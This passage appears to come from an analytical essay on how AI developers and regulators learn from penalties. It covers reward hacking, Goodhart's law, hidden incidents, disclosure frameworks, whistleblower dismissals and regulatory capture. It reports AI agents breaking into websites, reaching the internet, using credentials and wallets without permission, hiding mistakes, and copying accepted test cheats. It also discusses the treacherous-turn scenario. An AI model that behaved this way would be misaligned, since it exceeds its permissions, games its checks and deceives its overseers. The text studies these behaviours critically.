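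This fits the update rule well if a failure greatly surprises an organisation that expects success, while another success hardly surprises it at all. It also fits the older idea that a bad result makes a firm search for solutions. The early history of SpaceX looks similar. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times between March 2006 and August 2008, each time for a different reason that its engineers could find and fix, and reached orbit in September 2008.

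Rocket failures are unusually easy to learn from, however. When a launch fails, it does so within minutes and in public, while instruments record what each part was doing, and the organisation that built the rocket usually loses money and reputation. Few of the AI harms described so far have all these features. The crash of a self-driving car comes closest, while a gradual loss of trust in the news has almost none of them.

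The record may also make organisations look better at learning from failure than they are, because those that gave up after a bad launch made no later launches for the study to count. SpaceX nearly became one of them. Musk has said the company had money for a fourth Falcon 1 launch but not a fifth.

### Harm that ends the learning

An absorbing state is one that an agent can never leave. Bankruptcy is an absorbing state for a company, which cannot use what it learned while going bankrupt. Its rivals can still learn from the accident that bankrupted it, so the same accident may improve the rest of the industry. Human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI would be an absorbing state for everyone.

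Mathematical guarantees for trial-and-error learning generally exclude such states. *Q-learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gives the best-known guarantee, for a method that estimates the value of every action in every situation. The estimates eventually become correct if, among other conditions, the learner keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely, which it can't do if it is stuck in one state. In simulations, engineers avoid this problem by restarting the program after a failure, such as crashing a virtual car.

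A mistake can do much more harm when the learner cannot recover from it. Suppose a learner has to choose between two buttons 1,000 times. One button earns 1 point per press and the other earns nothing, but the learner does not know which is which. If it can switch after a wrong first guess, it loses only 1 point, so its average loss is 0.5 points. If the bad button ends the game instead, a wrong first guess loses all 1,000 points, and the average loss is 500. No learning method can reduce this average, because the learner has no information about which button is better before the first press.

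More general results support the same conclusion. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Cohen, Catt and Hutter study learners that are guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any world. Such a learner has to keep exploring. They prove that if its world contains traps and meets certain other assumptions, the learner will eventually be destroyed or left unable to act.

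Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, propose that a learner try only actions from which it can probably return. A Mars rover, for example, would explore a slope only if it predicted that it could climb back up. It would therefore need some knowledge of slopes before its first attempt. Society has to get this kind of prior knowledge from theory, tests in confined conditions or experience with something similar, and apply it through rules made in advance.

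Developers also cannot learn from an absorbing disaster, however large the penalty, because it leaves them no chance to change their policy afterwards. If each release of a powerful model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently ending human control, there would be a 37% chance that humans were still in control after 1,000 releases. Until control was lost, every developer would see a perfect record, and every update would favour another release.

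### The dispute over gradual release

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people have to foresee dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its future, and act before the first one occurs. The usual approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and improving afterwards is unworkable, he wrote, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors."

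Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) apply this to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can practise on AI systems too weak to defeat humanity, but will at some point build one that is strong enough, and their methods have to work on that system the first time. They compare this with a space probe, which nobody can fetch back for repairs, and note that probes fail even though engineers understand them far better than they understand AI. They want governments to stop the development of more powerful systems by international agreement.

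Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, had defended the opposite approach in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to requiring proof that something new is harmless before anyone tries it, which he called "trial without error". People learn what is dangerous mainly by trying things, so a society that forbids trials also loses the knowledge they would produce. Wildavsky thought that wealth, knowledge and the ability to recover protect a society from the many disasters nobody predicted better than precautions against the dangers it happened to think of. Caution can also cause irreversible harm, as when patients die while a good drug awaits approval.

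OpenAI makes a version of this argument. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that the company releases less powerful systems to learn from them and to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. A gradual approach gives people and governments time to adapt and lets the company find faults while they are still small. This argument agrees with much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the danger of a single attempt, but Altman hopes to replace that attempt with many smaller ones. He added that OpenAI would change its plans if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits.

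The disagreement depends largely on what happens before a disaster. For gradual release to work, a dangerous fault has to show itself first in an incident from which people can recover. Somebody has to recognise what it means and act before the next, stronger system arrives, and the repair has to work on that system too. Suppose that each of these four steps has an 80% chance of success. All four succeed with a probability of

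0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

so gradual release removes about 41% of the risk. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, it removes 81%. Either would be a large benefit for most technologies. Whether it is enough here depends on how large the risk was to begin with and on what people would lose by waiting.

Wildavsky's argument also depends on society being able to recover from errors that nobody predicted. That has been true of every technology so far, but as the example of the 1,000 releases shows, the record would look the same if an unrecoverable error were still to come.

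Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that there will be warning signs, but they have to assume that people will ignore or misunderstand them, or that repairs will remove the visible faults and leave the fatal one. One objection is that a weaker AI would probably try to escape human control and fail, which would be an extremely informative near miss. Bostrom gave a possible answer in *Superintelligence* (2014): an AI that understood its own weakness would cooperate until it no longer needed to, a change he called the treacherous turn. If so, good behaviour by weak systems would be poor evidence that strong ones will behave well. But this requires an AI to become able to plan and conceal such a strategy before it makes any revealing mistake, and nobody has shown that AI must develop in that order.

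There have been warnings so far. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal without injuring anyone, and the Australian government proposed new rules in response. OpenAI also tightened its containment after a model reached the internet. Advocates of gradual release expect recoverable incidents like these, but both happened during training or testing inside the company, where a policy of cautious release offers no protection. In Minab, the databases already contained warnings that the target information was out of date, but the commanders went ahead because they were in a hurry.

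## When developers learn to satisfy the reaction instead of reducing harm

Even a prompt penalty on the right company can teach it the wrong thing. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Gilbert and colleagues describe a program that has to find its way through a maze. Its designers reward it for getting closer to the exit, and it learns to go around the outside instead. In 2016 the OpenAI researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained a program on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. They report in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* that the boat never finished a race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire but scored about 20% more than human players.

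The same thing can happen when developers train AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that earlier training had rewarded cheating: "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway."

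Economists know a more general version as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." At first the measure follows what people care about, because nobody gains by separating the two. Once a reward depends on the measure, somebody can gain by improving the measure without improving what people care about.

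For a developer that the public punishes for visible incidents, the measure is roughly

expected penalty = number of harms × chance that each becomes known × penalty for each known harm

Suppose a developer causes 10 harms a year, half of them become known, and each known harm brings a penalty of 4. Its expected penalty is 20 a year. The developer could cut this to 10 by making its products safe enough to halve the number of harms, by keeping quiet so that half as many become known, or by lobbying to halve the penalty for each. Only safer products help the people who would have been hurt. If safer products cost 6, keeping quiet costs 2 and lobbying costs 3, the developer gains 4 from safer products, 8 from keeping quiet and 7 from lobbying. A developer that tried all three and followed the rewards would learn to keep quiet. This can happen without anyone planning it if the company promotes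 managers who had a quarter without a scandal, regardless of why there was none.

### Staying just inside the rule

Even a developer that works on the harm itself may reduce it only as far as a rule requires. French labour law imposes extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found far more French firms with 49 employees than with 50. The EU's AI Act has a similar threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer that stops just below that number avoids the presumption without making its model noticeably safer, although the European Commission can still designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

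*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates firms that learn where such a line is. All the parameters are invented, so the results show what follows from the paper's assumptions and can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in any real industry.

The simulated market has 80 firms. In each period, a firm picks one of seven strategies, ranging from doing much more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The safest strategy has a cost of 0.210 and a harm of 0.030, in arbitrary units. Staying very close to the legal limit has a cost of only 0.042 but a harm of 0.165. The firm's risk then moves gradually towards the level its strategy aims for. A firm obeys the law if its risk is at or below a threshold, initially 0.58. A law-abiding firm counts as being at the edge if its risk is within 0.045 of that threshold.

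The firms learn by Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a table with an estimated value, Q, for every action a in every situation s. After each action it corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q(s′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the situation the learner ends up in, and best Q(s′) is the table's highest value for that situation. As before, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The learner usually picks the action with the highest value and sometimes tries another.

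Suppose a firm's table gives ordinary compliance a value of 2.0 and moving to the edge a value of 1.5. The firm tries the edge, earns 3, and ends up in a situation whose best entry is 2. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the entry for the edge becomes

1.5 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.5) = 1.83

A second result like this raises it to 2.13, and the firm now prefers the edge to ordinary compliance.

In He's model, a firm's reward is its profit minus the costs of compliance, expected penalties, the cost of changing strategy, and damage to its reputation. Harm therefore matters to a firm only if it leads to a penalty, a worse reputation or lost customers. Firms also copy rivals that make a lot of money. He simulated the market 30 times under each of five kinds of regulation, for 240 periods each time, and averaged the results from the last 30% of each run.

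| Regulation | Share of firms at the edge | Harm to consumers | Share of firms breaking the rule | Amount of rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never changed | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0.223 | 0 |
| Clear rule, never changed | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0.271 | 0 |
| Clear rule, updated when harm or crowding at the edge rises | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| Clear rule, set by a regulator that also learns by Q-learning | 0.382 | 0.183 | 0.185 | 3.111 |
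| Clear rule, updated, with random audits and a check on outcomes | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.211 | 0.200 |

Making the rule clear moved more firms close to its limit and increased harm. It also increased the share of firms breaking the rule, so some of the extra harm came from violations. Ordinary updates to the rule reduced harm a little but left just as many firms close to the limit, because firms moved when the limit did.

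The design in the last row did better without a larger audit budget. It made the exact margin that triggers an audit partly random, and it added an outcome check, which started a review when a firm seemed to be doing a lot of harm, even if the firm was within the rule. Removing the outcome check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. With neither safeguard but a third more audits, harm was 0.196. In this model, nearly all the benefit came from the outcome check.

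With the outcome check, the regulator intervened against 9.8% of firms per period, compared with 4.1% under the clear fixed rule. Some of those firms had presumably done little wrong, since the regulator's information about harm was late and unreliable. The regulator that learned by Q-learning also reduced harm, to 0.183, but it changed its rules more than twelve times as much as either of the other regulators that updated theirs. Such rules would be hard for businesses to plan around and for courts to apply. He suggests that this regulator may have had too little training.

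The vague rule did the least harm in the table, but this doesn't show that vague rules are better. The simulation assumes that under a "clear" rule, firms also adjust faster, copy each other more, and do more harm through loopholes. When only the regulator's measurements became more precise, the share of firms at the edge was 0.376 and the harm was 0.179, so most of the damage depends on the other assumptions. Enforcement in the model is also weak. Even in a variant with heavier penalties, open rule-breaking made up nearly half of firms' late choices under the clear fixed rule.

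Language models may soon help firms find loopholes in regulations. Liu and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning in 72 simulated social settings, such as finance, healthcare and immigration. In 32 of these, they used an old version of a regulation, from before lawmakers closed its known loopholes. They asked the model for strategies that would score well under the rules and never told it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered about 61% of the known loopholes, while the same model without the training found 43% with as many attempts and the same feedback. Each time the model exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule to close it, and the model moved on to subtler ones.

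The model's reward was zero for breaking a rule and highest for a legal strategy that beat the previous record, so it came close to rewarding loopholes without mentioning them. But many companies face similar incentives. A second language model simulated the outcomes, so a strategy that worked in the simulation might fail in a real market. Legislators could use the same method to test a draft law, but anyone planning to exploit the law could run the test too.

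An outcome check for AI would test what a system does more than which safeguards it has. The EU's ban on undressing apps requires adequate safeguards, and a developer might try to comply by installing a filter. An inspector who tried to produce the forbidden images would find out whether the filter works. Choosing the test at random would also make it harder for developers to fix only the audited task, as the face-analysis companies apparently did. But developers would know less about what they have to pass, and inspectors would have to keep inventing tests. The method doesn't help with harms that nobody can measure, which include many of the harms that AI does to the public.

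### Hiding the harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess. It could earn the reward by cleaning the room or by switching off its camera. Organisations can also avoid seeing problems, and the best evidence of this comes from workplaces that count injuries.

Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 apprentice carpenters in the United States for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (2013). Injury reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt. Rewards for a low injury count had little measurable association with reporting. The survey relied on workers' own accounts, and employers who discipline injured workers may be worse in other ways, so it doesn't prove that discipline caused the lower reporting.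 But many apprentices said they feared reprisals.

The pressure extends to people outside the firm. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed health practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third said employers or workers had pressed them to give less treatment than an injury needed, so that the employer would not have to record it. Undertreating injuries in this way lowers the recorded injury count but makes the harm to workers worse.

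Injury counts can also be accurate without measuring the main danger. In April 2010 the oil rig *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people. Managers were on board that day partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. Transocean, which owned the rig, later awarded its executives safety bonuses because it judged from its injury statistics that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

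A high count of reported failures may be a good sign. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected better-led teams to have fewer errors, but they had more on record. She attributed this to nurses in those units feeling safe enough to admit mistakes, so researchers found more of them. Eight units is a very small sample, but any count of reported failures depends on both how often people fail and how willing they are to admit it.

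### Protecting the people who report

American aviation's protection for people who report their own mistakes grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

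The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the national reporting programme that NASA soon took over. The FAA now waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the past five years can't use it.

Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment if they reported their own mistakes, and in 2000 the head of their association said on national television that this kept them silent. A 2001 law made the reports confidential, protected those who made them, and made it an offence not to report. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg's 2003 account of the reform, the air traffic control service went from about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers can't have made sixty times as many mistakes, so nearly all of the increase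 must have been mistakes they would previously have kept to themselves.

Such protection lets some people who broke the rules escape punishment, and victims and journalists may never learn who they were. It also suits pilots better than companies. A pilot who reports a confusing instruction may be saving their own life. An AI developer rarely faces that kind of risk, and if it could escape liability by reporting every harm, it would have much less reason to prevent harm. One way to encourage both reporting and prevention is to protect the employees who report while leaving the company liable for the harm.

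Regulators can also rely less on reports by measuring the harm from another source. In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 building contractors with medical data from an insurance programme that covered their workers. They also surveyed the workers about how each company treated safety. Contractors whose workers thought the company took safety seriously left 47% of injuries out of their logs, while the other contractors left out 81%. For AI, hospitals, insurers and outside researchers could supply a similar check, though this would cost money and involve some loss of privacy.

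### OpenAI's published cases

Outside researchers supplied such a check in September 2026. A group led by the Nightingale Collective found that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the group reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

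OpenAI may not have broken any rule by staying silent. It has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web notes that agents filling up a wiki do not fit neatly into either category.

Within two weeks OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It now intends to publish cases before fully investigating them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.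 In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had not been given.

The penalty for hiding seems to have worked here. Outsiders exposed something OpenAI had kept to itself, the company was embarrassed, and it began to disclose more. But the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, and outsiders have no complete list to compare them with.

The number 19 is therefore hard to interpret. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered many of them only months later. Better monitoring would have found more. Suppose a developer's agents misbehave 100 times a month, and it detects and publishes 20 of these cases. If it then halves the misbehaviour to 50 cases but improves its monitoring enough to detect and publish 40, its published count doubles even though its agents are safer. A rival that publishes nothing would look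 better throughout. If customers and legislators punish developers for high counts, OpenAI will learn to publish less and its rivals will learn not to start publishing.

Requiring all AI developers to report incidents under the same definitions would remove part of that disadvantage. OpenAI has said that no such standard exists and that it wants to work on one with other developers and governments. Until there is one, readers can learn more from how long a developer took to find and disclose each case, and whether outsiders found it first, than from the total number of cases it reports.

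### The dismissal of three safety researchers

How a developer treats individual employees also affects what the public learns about its failures, because much of that information comes from staff. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

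OpenAI says the three broke its rules on confidential information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, after an investigation, the company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

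The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes their conduct as normal for the company at the time. They deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models are to monitor.

Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him, given only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still working out its internal rules during the investigation. Wang says she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI models. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work and that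 he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements which account is right. Every developer needs to keep some things confidential, such as details that would help someone attack its systems, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a misconduct case. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, as many companies' policies would, but an employer that wanted to silence its critics could cite the same rule.

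The effect on the remaining staff may not depend on which account is true. They face a credit assignment problem, because they saw a severe penalty and have to guess what it was for. If they think Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, they will probably talk to outside evaluators less, even if the real reason was different. The three say in their letter that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, but the letter is the only evidence of this, and they have an obvious interest in the matter. OpenAI published four more cases a week after the letter, so disclosure did not stop. But those cases came through the official process, so they don't show whether an employee who disagrees with that process would still say so.

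The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it has not abandoned its safety commitment. Clear written rules would help whichever account is right, because employees would know what they may say and the company could point to the rule someone had broken.

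Legal protection for such employees is weak. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and that many of the dangers that worry AI researchers do not involve breaking the law. California's 2025 law on frontier models goes further, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees it covers. The law protects disclosures to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, which does not obviously include a private evaluator such as METR. Broader protection would make it harder to dismiss an employee who really had been careless with secrets. Lawmakers could limit that problem by protecting disclosures to a few approved bodies with their own duty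 of confidentiality, much as pilots report their mistakes to NASA.

### Changing the judge

A program might also raise its score by interfering with the mechanism that calculates it, which researchers call reward tampering. Designers can usually prevent this by denying the program access to that mechanism. But a government can't isolate itself from the companies it regulates, because they pay taxes, employ voters and have information it needs.

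In 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to soften the draft AI Act. The company argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, only in certain uses. The final law does not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, though it places separate duties on their providers. Other companies made the same argument. A model that writes both poems and medical advice doesn't fit easily into a law organised by use, so the argument may have been right, and the lobbying may have corrected a bad rule.

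Companies have much more reason to lobby than the public does. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If a weaker rule saves five developers $200 million each and costs 100 million people $20 each, the public loses twice as much as the developers gain. But each developer has $200 million at stake and can hire a team of lawyers, while hardly anyone would spend a week at hearings to save $20. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator consistently serves the industry instead of the public.

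Companies usually capture regulators without bribing them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry might gain undue influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider, while thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine control of information. These are opinions about what could happen, so they do not establish that anyone has captured a regulator. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warned in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people often allege capture merely because a decision pleased the industry. They ask for evidence of what the public interest required, and of industry action that moved the rule away from it.

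Control of information matters particularly in AI. Gilbert and colleagues use "regulatory capture" to describe cases where a company's technical choices determine what the authorities can see. A self-driving car that tracks other vehicles but not pedestrians' eye movements provides no data about where pedestrians are looking. If such cars dominate the roads, officials may start to define safe traffic by what the cars measure. Similarly, if only developers can test their most capable models, a regulator has to judge safety by the tests that developers chose.

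American aviation, which handles pilots' mistakes so well, also shows how dangerous this dependence can be. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not fully explain how much power new flight software had to push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated the certification work because it lacked the staff and expertise to do everything itself, and AI regulators have the same shortage. Hiring their own experts would help, but regulators would have to compete with developers' salaries. Banning experts from moving between industry and government would remove one source of industry influence, but it would also deprive regulators of many people who understand the models.

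Regulators often rely on private auditors, and the accuracy of the auditors' reports then depends heavily on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

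For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment combined these changes, it can't show which one mattered most. It does show that measuring harm more accurately can also reduce it, though this required higher fees and repeated inspections.

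AI auditing would be harder to organise in this way. Smoke can be measured with a standard instrument against an agreed limit, while AI auditors still disagree about what to test. Few people are qualified to do the work, and many of them move between auditors and developers. Korbak and colleagues mention that before joining OpenAI, Wang led a team at the British government's AI institute and Balesni helped found the evaluator Apollo Research. Such moves bring valuable experience into a company, but they may make auditors reluctant to offend a future employer.

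Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given developers of frontier models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the developers choose and pay these auditors themselves, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as those under the old system in Gujarat.

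## Other models of the same process: foresight, imitation, selection and control

The simple update rule explains a developer's caution by the penalties it has already received. Some developers have become more cautious without being penalized. Meta kept a model out of the EU before any regulator had fined it for such a model, and OpenAI removed live internet access from its most advanced training after an accident inside the company. Developers may also look ahead, copy each other, go out of business and leave the market to others, or keep a danger within limits set in advance. These explanations can be combined, but they predict different things about who changes and when.

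### Foresight

Under the update rule, a penalty makes the preceding action less likely, whatever the learner is trying to do and whether or not it knows that rewards exist. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that many researchers overlook this when they assume that a system trained with rewards will want rewards.

Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens the pursuit of pleasure only if the person was already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be. In a second example, someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The AI may work out that the button controls its training, but knowing this doesn't give it a motive to seize the button, because the training strengthened picking up trash. Turner uses the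 term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose the reward over finishing the task if it could have only one.

The argument applies to methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly. Turner has since come to think reward-seeking is somewhat more likely, partly because language models are trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins.

The same distinction applies to companies. Suppose two developers start testing their products after a fine, one because testing has become a habit among its engineers and the other because its lawyers expect a second fine if it doesn't. Outsiders can't tell them apart while the regulator is active. If the regulator loses its funding, the second developer stops testing at once, while the first continues until a series of profitable untested releases gradually breaks the habit.

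The second developer also reacts faster to a new threat. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a penalty from 10% to 40% cut the average reward for a release from 2.3 to 0.2, compared with 1 for testing longer. A developer that knows these numbers immediately switches to testing longer. A developer that follows the update rule with a learning rate of 0.5, and starts by releasing half the time, needs about 33 decisions before it releases only one time in ten, if every update has its average size.

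Psychologists can tell the two kinds of learner apart by devaluing a reward and checking whether the learner still works for it. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, they then gave some of the rats the pellets together with an injection that made them ill. In a later test where pressing produced no pellets, those rats pressed less than the others. Pressing had never led to a bad result for them, so they must have used what they knew about the pellets. A year later, Adams found that rats with much more practice kept pressing, apparently out of habit.

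A similar test for developers would be to announce a new penalty and count the changes they make before any of them has incurred it. Mine owners in the United States behaved like the first group of rats, since they improved safety once investors were going to see their records.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a clearer case of acting early, because no new law prompted it. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also promised up to $100 million in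 free use of the model.

The simple update rule doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted this model. Nobody had penalised the company for releasing a model like it, since no such release had taken place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need.

The restriction had some advantages for Anthropic, though. It brought publicity and a closer relationship with the US government, and the partners would pay once the free use ran out. Anthropic also had some relevant experience, having reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It may have been concerned about harm to others, its own liability, or both, and the decision would probably have looked the same either way.

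Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. In June it released the next model of this class in two forms. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and offered Mythos 5 without those safeguards to a few trusted partners. Because it foresaw the risk, the company postponed the general release until it had safeguards, which is a more precise response than becoming less willing to release.

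Foresight is much worse at explaining why companies ignore warnings. Before OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off, but the company relied on the user data. A company can foresee only harms that somebody there has imagined, and that person may have no say in the decision.

Reinforcement learning can include foresight. Model-based methods learn to predict the results of actions, so they can evaluate actions they have never tried. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and video games, plans its moves this way. A defender of the comparison can therefore reply that Mythos is evidence only against the simple rule. But if the comparison also includes planning based on any prediction a company might make, it rules out almost nothing that companies do on purpose.

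### Imitation

A developer can also learn from what happens to others. If developers reacted to a rival's penalty as they would to their own, one public fine could make a whole industry careful.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested something similar on about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled by whether the system had accepted it.

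| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments with slightly different instructions, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of the accepted cheat is far too large for this to matter. Nobody changed the models' parameters during the experiments. The agents behaved differently because of what they read, much as Grok did when it found the "MechaHitler" meme.

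The 68% counts against the expectation that a visible penalty deters onlookers. If agents had learned from their teammate's penalty as if it were their own, they should have cheated less than agents who had never seen a cheat, but they cheated more. Even when lone agents had read the strong hint that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, only 44% cheated. The note about the penalty reduced copying from 96% to 68%, but it did not undo the effect of seeing the cheat, because the agents had learned that the cheat was possible and how to write it. The evidence from the AI reviewer is weaker, because 34% lies between the rates for agents who had seen no cheat under different instructions.

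The psychologist Albert Bandura found the same distinction between learning an act and performing it. In a 1965 experiment, children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Those who saw the adult punished copied the attack less than those who saw the adult rewarded or saw no consequence. The difference disappeared when Bandura then offered the children treats for showing what the adult had done, so the children who saw the punishment had learned the attack too but had been less willing to perform it.

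By this reasoning, rivals who read a news report about a fined developer also learn what the developer did and how much it earned before the fine. Other companies learned from the 2026 scandal over Grok's image editor that regulators would object to such a product, but also that it would attract users quickly.

However, AI agents are a poor model of companies in two respects. A penalty on a teammate did not affect the other agents and was little evidence of what would happen to them, while a company can expect a regulator to treat it as it treated a rival. The agents also had no honest way to pass the tests. Vaid also found differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

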